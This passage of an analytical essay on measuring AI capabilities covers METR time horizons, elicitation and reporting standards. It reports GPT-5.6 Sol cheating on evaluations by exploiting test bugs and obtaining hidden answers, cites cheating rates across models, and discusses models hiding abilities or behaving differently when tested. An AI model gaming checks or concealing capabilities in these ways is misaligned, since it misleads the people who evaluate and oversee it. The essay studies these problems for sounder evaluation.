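where $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta = 1$, a model with an eight-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a two-hour task, 50% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. This is a form of item response theory in which the logarithm of human time stands in for difficulty.

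The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

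The human times also depend on how METR counts unfinished attempts. For most tasks, METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Dropping an attempt that someone gave up on after ten hours, for example, makes the task look shorter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the individual horizon figures.

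### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite before the model's release. OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw chain of thought. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

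METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The 270 hours equal nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out.

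The horizon is so sensitive because few of the tasks provide much information about a model this strong. A run is most informative when the model has about an even chance of succeeding. In the formula above, with $\beta$ known, the information in a run is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.05 when $p$ is 95%. The horizon of a model that nearly always solves short tasks therefore depends mainly on the long ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR says that dropping the cheating runs left it with no data for several informative long tasks.

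An invented model that attempts tasks of four lengths, with ten runs at each, shows how this happens:

| Human time for the task | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 64 hours | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The horizon can be fitted with $\beta$ fixed at 1 or with $\beta$ estimated from the same results:

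| Treatment of cheating runs | Horizon with $\beta = 1$ | Horizon with $\beta$ estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| Dropped | 15 hours | 29 hours |
| Successes | 122 hours | No meaningful value |

With the cheating runs removed, the longest remaining task takes 16 hours, and the model passes 3 of its 5 runs on it. The data don't show how long a task must be before the model fails more often than it succeeds, so the horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If cheating counts as success, the model does as well on 64-hour tasks as on one-hour tasks, so the curve never falls to 50%.

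A strong model can cause a similar problem without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR's 12-hour estimate for it had an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

### What each horizon would mean

The 11.3-hour figure estimates how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete within the rules, given its tendency to break them. It is the most useful of the three figures for someone who needs the work done as instructed, and it would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. It probably underestimates the model's underlying ability, because the model may have been able to solve some of the tasks where it broke the rules while still following them.

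The figure of over 270 hours measures how long a task the model can get the scoring program to accept, whether or not it follows the rules. It depends on the loopholes in these tasks and could fall sharply if METR closed them. It is weak evidence of skill at software engineering, though it may interest someone who wants to know how easily the model can defeat automatic checks.

The model probably didn't cheat equally often in runs it would have passed and runs it would have failed, so 71 hours may not be an accurate estimate of the horizon without cheating. If the model cheats mainly when it gets stuck, the runs left after excluding those with cheating are disproportionately successes, and the estimate is too high.

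METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating, and METR regards its suite as unreliable above 16 hours. Even the interval around 11.3 hours extends well past 16 hours, and it reflects only one way of counting the cheating.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable judgment, but it relies partly on the developer's own results. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, so OpenAI also had to approve the published summary. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed the conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

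### Whether cheating should count as failure

A model that cheats by obtaining the expected answer has not written the program the task asked for. A user who gave it the same job would get software that passes the tests but may not work. Giving credit for this would also reward developers whose models are best at finding loopholes. The behavior also occurs outside tests. Transformer reports that, in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. On this view, the score should reflect the tendency to cheat, at least if it is meant to describe deployed performance.

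The main objection to counting cheating as failure is that a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Suppose two models could each solve 60% of the tasks honestly, but one never cheats and the other cheats in 20% of its runs, regardless of difficulty. If cheating counts as failure, they score 60% and 48%, although their ability is the same. A clearer instruction might raise the second model's score to 60%. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, and OpenAI attributes some of GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior to interpreting instructions too permissively.

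The objection matters most for dangerous capabilities, where an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. Buyers have less reason to worry about it, because the model they get will behave the same way.

Models can differ enough in how often they cheat to affect rankings. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, measured cheating rates across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* lists 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates may be much lower on an ordinary benchmark, because these scenarios are designed to test for cheating. Still, the way an evaluator counts cheating could make little difference to the score of a model like Astra and a large difference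 to that of a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Counting cheating as failure also works only when the evaluator notices the cheating. If a model solves 50% of the tasks honestly and cheats successfully on another 20%, and the evaluator catches four-fifths of the cheating, the score will be 54%. A model that hid its cheating better would score higher. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs before the final scoring. The reviewers' judgment can lower a score, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 rule about discretion unless they apply a definition METR set beforehand.

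An evaluator who wants to know what the model could do honestly can close the loophole, state the rule more clearly and run the task again. Repeating every run of that task is better than repeating only the cheating ones, because some models may cheat only after an honest attempt has failed, and rerunning just those attempts would give them a second chance. Repeating every run is expensive for tasks that take a person days, and the model may find another loophole. But of these options, only rerunning the task produces honest attempts at the long tasks, which the estimate of Sol's horizon lacked.

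### METR's November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026, presents METR's latest evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

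The longer tasks address the weakness that made Sol's horizon unstable. With more tasks above 16 hours, losing a few to cheating or crashes would leave more evidence about where a strong model starts to fail. Human marking, as in the evaluation-design task, also reduces what a model can gain by exploiting an automatic scorer, although a person can also miss a well-hidden shortcut. METR still needs a rule about cheating even with both changes, because a model that cheats on most of the longest tasks would leave few honest attempts at them.

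## Whether a score under hypothetical elicitation can be defined

Nobody observed how GPT-5.6 Sol would have done on METR's long tasks without cheating, or how Claude Fable 5 would have answered the questions that its classifiers blocked. People who make decisions about AI models often want a score of this kind, and they describe it as what the model would get "if properly elicited". Whether that phrase names a definite quantity depends on an argument with four premises:

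1. A hypothetical score has a definite value only if someone states what would be different.
2. If evaluators may change anything they like, the best possible score is 100% for almost every model.
3. If they may use only a stated class of methods, the best score is a definite number.
4. Experiments can show that this number is at least a certain size. Showing that it is no larger takes further assumptions.

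All four have critics. The first has caused the fiercest dispute, mainly among epidemiologists who wanted to know how long obese people would live if they were thinner.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe results that nobody observed as potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the example of a fourth grader who could spend a year on a new arithmetic program or on the standard one. The child $u$ has two potential outcomes, the test score after the new program, $Y_t(u)$, and the score after the standard one, $Y_c(u)$. The effect of the new program on this child is

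$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

Nobody can observe this difference, because the child cannot spend the same year twice.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to language models and writes $Y(a)$ for the outcome if developers had made decision $a$, such as choosing a different prompt template. Evaluators have an advantage over teachers because they can copy the weights and run one copy under each condition. They still have to assume that the copies behave alike apart from the change. Holland makes the same point about a light switch. We think we know what the light would have done if nobody had touched the switch only because the light hasn't been flickering by itself. The assumption is usually safe for fixed weights, but it fails if the hosting service changes something or the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

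An effect also needs a baseline. According to *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking and prevent it relative to smoking two packs. Similarly, "elicitation added 20 points" is incomplete until the evaluator names the setup that scored 20 points lower.

### Stating what would be different

*Does water kill?* (Hernán, 2016) asks a question that has no single answer, because drinking a glass of water and being hit by a tsunami are both exposures to water. The paper is about consistency, the condition that the outcome we observe in someone who received a treatment equals that person's potential outcome under the treatment. The condition fails when one name covers several treatments with different results. Hernán and Taubman had earlier made this objection to studies of obesity and mortality. Diet and exercise might bring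 the same person to the same weight but lead to different lifespans.

"Properly elicited" also doesn't define a single score, because a better prompt, a new scaffold and a week of fine-tuning could each count as proper elicitation, and they would usually give different scores. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about one testing configuration.

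*eAppendix for “On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework”* (VanderWeele, 2018) gives a formal test for whether a hypothetical is definite enough. The description of the change, together with the state of the rest of the world and the laws of nature, has to fix one outcome for each individual, or one probability distribution over outcomes. "The patient takes pill A instead of pill B" usually passes, but it fails if the outcome depends on whether the patient takes the pill in the morning or the evening. "The town is at 40 degrees instead of 30" fails because the wind, the air pressure and the weather in neighboring towns would also have to differ, and the description leaves open how. VanderWeele does not require that people be able to make the change, and accepts a hypothetical change to a gene that nobody can yet edit.

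Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, thinks this demand is a mistake. Tire pressure, for example, affects how bumpy a ride is, however the pressure got that way. Pearl defines the effect of a variable by imagining the smallest change that sets it to a given value and leaves everything else as it was, even if no real action is that precise. Someone who took this view of AI evaluation could imagine setting a model's refusals to zero without changing anything else about it, and treat the resulting score as definite even if no laboratory knew how to produce it.

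This works well for a classifier. For refusals that come from training, it requires a causal model in which refusing is a separate variable from the model's skills, and researchers have not agreed on such a causal model for a large network. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) raises the problem for honesty. Developers can try to make a model more honest through several training methods, so a theory of honesty's effects has to specify how the model's other attributes may change along with it. Pearl also accepts that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", gives a range of values instead of one. "Train the model not to refuse" is partly specified in the same way, so Pearl and Hernán should agree on this example.

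Other critics worry that the demand would rule out real causes. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, argue that its supporters in practice consider only interventions that people can carry out. Yet heat waves kill people even though nobody can stop one, and doctors considered high cholesterol a cause of heart disease long before statins could lower it. When VanderWeele and others replied that an intervention must be well defined but need not be feasible, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to*, answered that nobody had made clear what an intervention is or what makes one well defined. VanderWeele's later test partly answers this complaint, but it relies on the laws of nature, and VanderWeele concedes that philosophers dispute what those are.

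The first premise still holds despite these objections, but in a weaker form. The change must be specified, but it need not be practical. For example, the score a model would reach after a training run that nobody could afford can be definite even if it is unknown.

### Why the maximum needs a limit

Suppose evaluators may use any method at all. They could train the model on the answers to the test, or give it a tool that looks them up. Either would take almost any working model to about 100%, so with $\mathcal{M}_{\text{all}}$ as the class of all methods,

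$$\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}_{\text{all}}} \theta(S_m, C_m, D) \approx 1$$

whichever weights the evaluator started from. A small model from years ago would tie with the best model of 2026.

Limiting the effort does not solve this, because this kind of cheating takes little effort. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions, so at two bits per answer the whole key fits in 50 bytes, and an evaluator could paste it into the prompt in seconds. The limit therefore has to exclude certain kinds of method as well as those that take too much effort.

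People who talk about proper elicitation don't mean giving the model the answers, so the phrase already contains an unstated limit, and the remaining question is where that limit lies. One possible limit is to keep the test tasks secret. This stops evaluators from supplying the answers, but a scaffold could still pass every question to a stronger model, or a developer could train the weights for months on similar tasks. If secrecy is the only limit, the maximum score is roughly that of the best system anyone could build from or around those weights, which would also be much the same for most models.

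One could instead permit only methods that reveal an ability and exclude those that teach one. This rule correctly excludes answer keys. But the fine-tuning experiments showed that the boundary between revealing and teaching is gradual, so someone still has to choose how many examples or bits of information a method may supply.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* sets an unusually clear limit on help, because a model gets only the correct answers to named earlier steps. Models that process images and text solved 41% of the cognitive tasks without help and 72% with every earlier answer. Across the benchmark, supplying only the most useful earlier answer gave 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. Even this limit allows more help in some tasks than in others. If the task is to add up the dice in a picture, a model given the number on each die only has to do the addition.

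### What a stated class makes definite

If the class is a list of 20 fully specified setups, each has an expected score, and the highest of the 20 is a definite number even if nobody runs any of them. A class can also be infinite, such as all prompts under a certain length combined with numerical settings that vary continuously. No score can exceed 100%, so there is still a smallest number that no method's score exceeds, although perhaps no method reaches it.

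In practice, however, classes are rarely given as lists. What "anything a skilled engineer could do in a week" covers depends on the engineer. VanderWeele addresses this sort of vagueness by arguing that definiteness comes in degrees, and that a description only has to be precise enough to fix the outcome in question. This is easier when the outcome is coarser. For example, a vaguely described treatment might not fix a patient's exact blood pressure but could still settle whether it is above or below 130.

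Suppose that three reasonable readings of "a skilled engineer's week" give maximum scores of 41%, 44% and 47%. The elicited capability then has no single value to the nearest percentage point. If a regulator's threshold is 60%, the model is below it on every reading, so the vagueness doesn't affect the result. If the threshold is 45%, the model exceeds it on only one reading, and the regulator would have to say more about the engineer.

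*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to handle a description that covers several versions of a change. Researchers can specify the change more fully, try several versions and show that the results agree, or define an average over the versions. Averaging requires weights, and VanderWeele explains that the natural weights are how often each version occurs in the population under study. For elicitation, evaluators would need to know how often attackers use each method, which they can only guess.

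Yang and colleagues also show why measuring the effect of a change requires a control. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer almost as often, 14.1% of the time, so the first result is weak evidence of bias. An evaluator who trains a model not to refuse could similarly train a second copy for just as long on unrelated harmless text. Any change in score that both copies share probably comes from the extra training rather than the loss of refusals.

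The class of elicitation techniques also needs a date, because people keep inventing new ones. A date keeps the score definite, but the score becomes less useful each month.

### Four hypotheticals in order of definiteness

Evaluators who want to look behind a model's refusals have at least four different hypotheticals to choose from. The table puts the most definite first:

| Hypothetical | What someone still has to state | What changes besides the refusals |
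|---|---|---|
| The same weights without a classifier | Which classifiers are off, and what used to happen to blocked requests | Any fallback model no longer takes part |
| The same weights with a better scaffold | The scaffold, its tools and the inference budget | Memory, tools and time, with the software doing some of the work |
| The model after training not to refuse | The starting version, the examples and the training procedure | The weights, and so possibly skills and other habits |
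| The model "if it really tried" | What counts as trying, and how to bring it about | Whatever else the chosen substitute for trying affects |

Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 come close to the ideal case. They share the same weights, so Anthropic can run both on the same task and see both potential outcomes. But "without the safeguards" can mean several things. At launch, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for its Mythos partners. It also planned a program for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

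The baseline score also depends on how the system is set up. For its published comparison on cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic set Fable 5 to block requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and Fable made no progress. If the fallback had been on, Opus would have done some of the tasks, and removing the classifiers would have appeared to make less difference.

A hypothetical about a "better" scaffold is indefinite until the evaluator names the software, the tools and the budget. It is then about as definite as one about switching off a classifier. Changing the scaffold also leaves the model itself unchanged, at least on one way of drawing the boundary between the model and the system around it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, distinguishes the bare model, for which prompts and tool results are simply more input, from the deployed system, which becomes a different system when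 any part changes. But changing the scaffold is a poor way to isolate the effect of refusals. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused far less often in Claude Code than in Pi on one test. Those scaffolds also differ in many other ways, so a higher score in one of them could have several causes.

Training a model not to refuse ranks lower because it changes the weights. In Mahran's terms, the result is a different agent, and Holland holds more generally that a unit whose attribute has changed is no longer the same unit. The new model's score is well enough defined if the developer states the full procedure. Treating that score as a fact about the old model also requires assuming that the training removed the refusals and changed nothing else important.

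Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5 relied on this assumption. The expert red-teaming and the trials of how much the model helps people used a helpful-only variant from an earlier stage of training. Anthropic did not compare that variant directly with the final model, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. The variant still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the harmful or dual-use tasks, which Anthropic judged too few to affect its conclusions. The tests therefore measured an earlier version with most of its refusals removed, which is probably a good guide to the final model.

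Holland's exam example shows what is wrong with the last hypothetical, which is the one people use most naturally. A student might do well on an exam because her teacher coached her, because she studied, or because she is a woman. A researcher could give or withhold coaching. Being a woman is an attribute, and Holland allows only statements of association about attributes. Studying is harder to classify because it is voluntary. A researcher could count the hours she spends with a book open, but that measures something other than studying.

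Evaluators who ask what a model would score if it really tried are asking about the effect of effort, which they cannot set directly. They can tell the model to do its best, offer it a reward, train it on a correct demonstration or make it reason for longer. Each of these interventions gives a score with a clear meaning, but none is the same as trying. The number of reasoning tokens, for example, measures the length of the reasoning rather than the effort behind it. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes a rule that many researchers follow, under which a variable's effects are suitable for study only if there are well-defined interventions on that variable. Effort in a language model does not yet meet this condition. The conditional account avoids the difficulty only by leaving out the tasks that the model never attempts.

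A model's score "if it really tried" might become definable later. In Pearl's view, an internal state has the same effects however it came about, and researchers are learning to change such states directly. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 included inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated. If researchers found a similar representation of effort and could increase it without disturbing much else, "if it really tried" would become nearly as definite a condition as "without the classifier".

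### What an experiment can establish

Every method that an evaluator tries from the class gives a lower bound, because the best method must do at least as well:

$$\theta_{\text{el}}(\mathcal{M}, L) \;\ge\; \theta(S_m, C_m, D) \quad \text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M} \text{ with } c(m) \le L$$

If a setup solves 60 of 100 fresh tasks, the standard error is 4.9 points, so with 95% confidence its true success rate is above about 52%, and so is the elicited capability. With the same confidence, this setup's true rate is below about 68%, but that upper bound doesn't apply to the model, since a setup that nobody tried might score 90%.

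The term "upper bound" causes confusion here. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that evaluators look for the upper bound of what agents can achieve by giving them ample resources and letting people help with obstacles such as CAPTCHAs and broken infrastructure. This is sensible because a single well-documented success can show what is possible, while measuring average performance takes a large sample. But that success is a *lower* bound on elicited capability, and the description of the method should include the human help.

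*LLM Capability Limits* (2026) treats demonstrated performance as an inner boundary that elicitation pushes outward. It proposes reporting the gap between this boundary and an outer one, which is difficult to find.

Narrow classes are an exception because their upper bounds are easy to get. If a class contains only four scaffolds, an evaluator can test all four and use ordinary statistics to set both a lower and an upper limit. The result holds even if the model hides an ability in all four, because its elicited capability for that class is then low by definition. But a thief with the weights would try more than four scaffolds, so the classes that matter to a safety team are broad, and upper bounds for those are hard to get.

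Mahran proves that behavioral tests of a model that might be hiding something have a limit that more effort cannot remove. In the proof, the model and the evaluator can each tell some inputs apart and not others. If the model can't distinguish two inputs, it has to answer them alike, so an evaluator who can distinguish them can detect the failure. But a model that can make every distinction the evaluator can, and more, can ignore the extra ones and answer exactly as a weaker model would, so its answers would not reveal that it was hiding anything. Mahran concludes that a safety argument based on behavior alone has to assume that the model is cooperating.

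The theorem is about perfect imitation and assumes that the model could work out the right pretense for every input, which Mahran acknowledges is a further ability that the theory does not represent. Imperfect pretense leaves traces, and Mahran allows that a more perceptive evaluator may find them. Mahran also discusses experiments in which researchers exposed hidden ability by adding random noise to the weights, a method that does more than examine the model's chosen answers. The result means that behavioral tests cannot provide certainty, though they can still provide good evidence.

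### Evidence for an upper bound

To get from "we reached 52%" to "nobody could get above 65%", an evaluator has to assume something about the methods that nobody tried.

The most natural support for a claimed ceiling on a model's score is a curve that flattens as effort increases. If one day of work on a model gives 40%, two days 50%, four days 55% and eight days 57.5%, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and the curve points to a ceiling of 60%. This estimate assumes that further work will be of the same kind, and it can be badly wrong if another kind remains untried. In ARC Prize's standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra's gains from extra reasoning effort shrank as its score approached 63%, and a reader of that curve might have guessed at a limit below 70%. In the scaffold that preserved its reasoning, the model scored 98.6%.

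Forecasts based on earlier models have the same weakness. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicted how models would do on hard questions from transcripts of their correct answers to easier ones. Comparing transcripts in pairs gave about a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of models from the previous six months. But predictions based on comparisons from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. An evaluator who had used those predictions as a ceiling would have set it too low for the new models.

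Another kind of evidence is whether independent teams can improve a score. METR's guidelines already treat a score as suspect if another team could quickly improve it. Suppose there is an even chance that a large improvement exists, and that any competent team would find it half the time. If three teams look separately and fail, the chance that it exists falls to 11%. This calculation assumes that the teams are independent, but in practice they read the same papers and try the same tricks. If half of all possible improvements use an idea that no current team has had, three failures lower the chance only to 36%, and no number of failures can lower it below 33%. The teams also need the same access to the model as the people they stand in for.

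Planted abilities, like those in the password experiments, test the searchers. If a team finds 20 out of 20, its true rate of missing them could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Planted abilities can also put a number on what the search leaves behind. Say that a method always recovers at least 80% of the hidden performance in the planted models, and that it raises a new model from 10% to 30%. If the method works as well on the new model, the most that model could reach is

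$$10 + \frac{30 - 10}{0.8} = 35\%$$

This argument holds only if a planted ability is at least as hard to find as a natural one. Experiments so far give reason to doubt that, since abilities hidden from the start of training were harder to unlock than those hidden afterward.

Developers sometimes infer an upper bound on one model's capabilities from their assessment of another. Anthropic based its finding that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could not automate AI research on its assessment of a more capable earlier model. The inference is sound if the earlier model really was stronger at everything relevant and the earlier assessment was right. Anthropic could not use it for Mythos 5, its most capable model yet, so it relied on the model's failings in months or weeks of internal work and on the absence of a sustained doubling in the company's pace of research. Both kinds of evidence come from people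 who had strong reasons to get as much out of the model as they could, though neither sets an upper bound on a benchmark score.

A developer can use a safety margin to allow for elicitation methods that its search missed. If a model would be dangerous at 60%, the developer might add safeguards when the measured score reaches 45%. The margin has to be larger than the gain from later methods, and the best guide to that gain is how much earlier models improved. Suppose that nine earlier models each gained at most 15 points from methods people invented after release. If the tenth is typical of the series, there is a one-in-ten chance that it will gain more than any of them did. A model trained in a new way may not be typical, in which case the developer can only guess how large the margin should be.

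Combining these kinds of evidence helps most when they would fail for different reasons. A flat curve and three unsuccessful teams may both mislead for the same reason, that nobody has thought of the method that would work. Tests with planted abilities don't address this either, because they measure how well people apply existing methods. Only the margin allows for new methods, and it assumes they will be about as powerful as the old ones.

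### Who chooses the class

Some people think the decision being made should settle which methods count. In a similar spirit, Hernán, quoted by Vandenbroucke and colleagues, asks what use an ill-defined effect would be to a policymaker who has to turn it into an intervention. Fine-tuning by a skilled team, for instance, counts for a company that publishes its weights but may not count for one that keeps them private. The decision gives a reason to include some methods and exclude others, which an appeal to "proper" elicitation does not. This approach also means that two agencies considering different attackers could publish different capabilities for the same weights, and both would have to redo their assessments when the attackers changed.

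Others want a property of the model alone. Pearl makes the best case for this in a discussion of smoking. Governments can restrict advertising but can't stop people from smoking. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking itself, because it reflects human biology and carries over from one country to another, while the effect of an advertising ban depends on how people respond to advertisements. Knowing the effect of smoking helps to predict the results of many policies. A comparable measure of a model would help to predict what customers and thieves could each get it to do, and what it could do with next year's scaffolds.

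No such measure exists yet. The conditional account needs a list of permitted background conditions, and estimates of a latent trait depend on which questions and models were used. The transcript study is somewhat encouraging because how a model solved easy problems helped predict how it would do on hard ones, as we would expect if both depended on the same ability. But in mathematics and science, the study's best method did no better than the simple baseline in four of the ten periods tested.

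The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because a model's weights fix an expected score for every fully specified method. The complete function from methods to scores is therefore a property of the model. Someone has to make a choice only when reducing that function to one number, by deciding which methods to take the maximum over. People who hope for a single intrinsic capability are in effect assuming that the function is simple enough for a few scores to predict the rest. The scaffold comparisons partly support this assumption, since most models' scores changed little between scaffolds but a few changed greatly.

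## Stating the measured quantity in reports and rules

Readers can interpret a capability score only if the evaluator states the method behind it, and academic papers rarely describe that method fully.

### What academic papers disclose

*Frontier Lag* is an audit of papers that test named language models on applied work, such as diagnosing patients or writing code. The researchers searched the OpenAlex database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. A DeepSeek model read the titles and abstracts, kept the 18,574 papers that met the criteria, and recorded which models each one tested and how. Two people independently coded a sample as a check. The researchers could also get a machine-readable full text for 4,766 papers, and these gave the following disclosure rates:

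| Detail | Share of papers that stated it, where it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every elicitation setting that applied | 1.2% |

The last figure is 36 papers out of 3,052. The share rose from 0.6% of papers published in 2023 to 3.0% of those published in 2026. The standard is strict, because a paper fails if it leaves out a single setting, even though a paper that doesn't mention tools probably didn't use any. Silence about reasoning mode is harder to interpret, since some models reason by default and others don't. The audit did not check whether papers explained how they counted refusals, crashes or cheating, so the share that fully stated the quantity they measured can only be lower.

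Leading journals do better on some details. *Frontier Lag* cites an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in top journals. Of these papers, 96.9% gave the model's version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% reported on web access.

Missing details matter more when a paper draws broad conclusions. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested, and the odds of this rose by 23% a year. The median paper's best model trailed the strongest available one by 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But when a paper gave no test date, the researchers usually assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a ranked model, the median gap was 3.52 points. The researchers did not rerun any tests,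 so the audit doesn't show how many conclusions a newer model or better elicitation would have changed.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) points out that recent system cards from some of the largest developers contain very little information about why the company chose its benchmarks, or whether it ran others that it did not report.

### What current guidance recommends

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. (The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.) NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as covering how to set objectives, choose benchmarks, run tests and report results. NIST took comments until March 31, and the international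 network's July guidance still links to the draft.

According to Smith, the draft recommends that evaluators first document what they want to measure and how they will use the results, and avoid claims broader than the test supports. dcod.ch's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that evaluators should record settings such as reasoning effort, and gives the example of a budget of 500,000 weighted input and output tokens for an agent.

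The NIST AI 800-2 draft lets the evaluator choose which quantity to estimate. Under the draft, "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", while other evaluations may focus on typical performance. It also treats the number of runs per task mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, Princeton researchers say repeated runs should be a basic requirement. They tested 14 models, with five runs per task, and found that accuracy had risen steadily since early 2024 while reliability had barely improved, a difference that a buyer who saw only average accuracy would miss.

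For elicitation, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to explore with two to five tasks, tune on 70–80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It also advises them to record every setting they tried and why they rejected it. The split is only a rule of thumb, and it would make the final score less precise on a small benchmark. A quarter of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is about 50. For a model scoring near 50%, using only those questions would increase the margin of error for generalized accuracy from about 7 percentage points either way to about 14.

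The same document recommends that evaluators describe any attempts to get around a model's safeguards and what effect they had. It gives no rule for scoring refusals and says there is no robust way to avoid unintended ones. For cheating, it recommends cutting off internet access where possible and scanning transcripts, but doesn't specify whether a cheating run should count as a failure. Evaluators also have to judge for themselves whether a fault justifies rerunning part of a test. Tests of agents, where scaffolds and budgets matter most, are formally outside the document's scope, though many of its practices apply to them.

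NIST divides cheating by AI models into "solution contamination", where the model gets hold of the answer, and "grader gaming", where it exploits a weakness in the automatic scorer. Reporting separate counts would help readers judge what a change in the test would fix, because blocking internet access, for example, does little about a scorer that accepts incomplete work.

In PREP-Eval, Carro and colleagues propose that evaluators set their goals, design the test, write a project plan and register all of this before running anything. Evaluators may change the plan later if they document and justify each change. Registration makes it harder to choose a rule for handling refusals after seeing which one gives the better score, but only if the plan covers refusals.

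Jo and Wilson propose a one-page Evaluation Card with four entries:

- what a higher score should mean
- whether the tasks depend on separate skills
- which sources of variation the evaluator averages over and which stay fixed
- whether the conclusions hold under other theories of capability

The third entry covers most of what a reader needs to know about elicitation. For instance, Jo and Wilson averaged scores over different wordings in their own experiment, kept the sampling settings fixed, and gave the models no earlier conversation. The card has no entry for runs that end abnormally.

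NIST, the Network, and Carro and colleagues all recommend writing down the objective before testing starts, and the first entry on Jo and Wilson's card serves the same purpose. All four also favor recording the choices that affect the result. But an evaluator could follow the Network's advice and complete the card without stating whether a refused run counted as a failure. The guidance for drug trials is stricter on this point and calls for trialists to decide in advance how to handle each kind of interruption.

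### Legal requirements and capability thresholds

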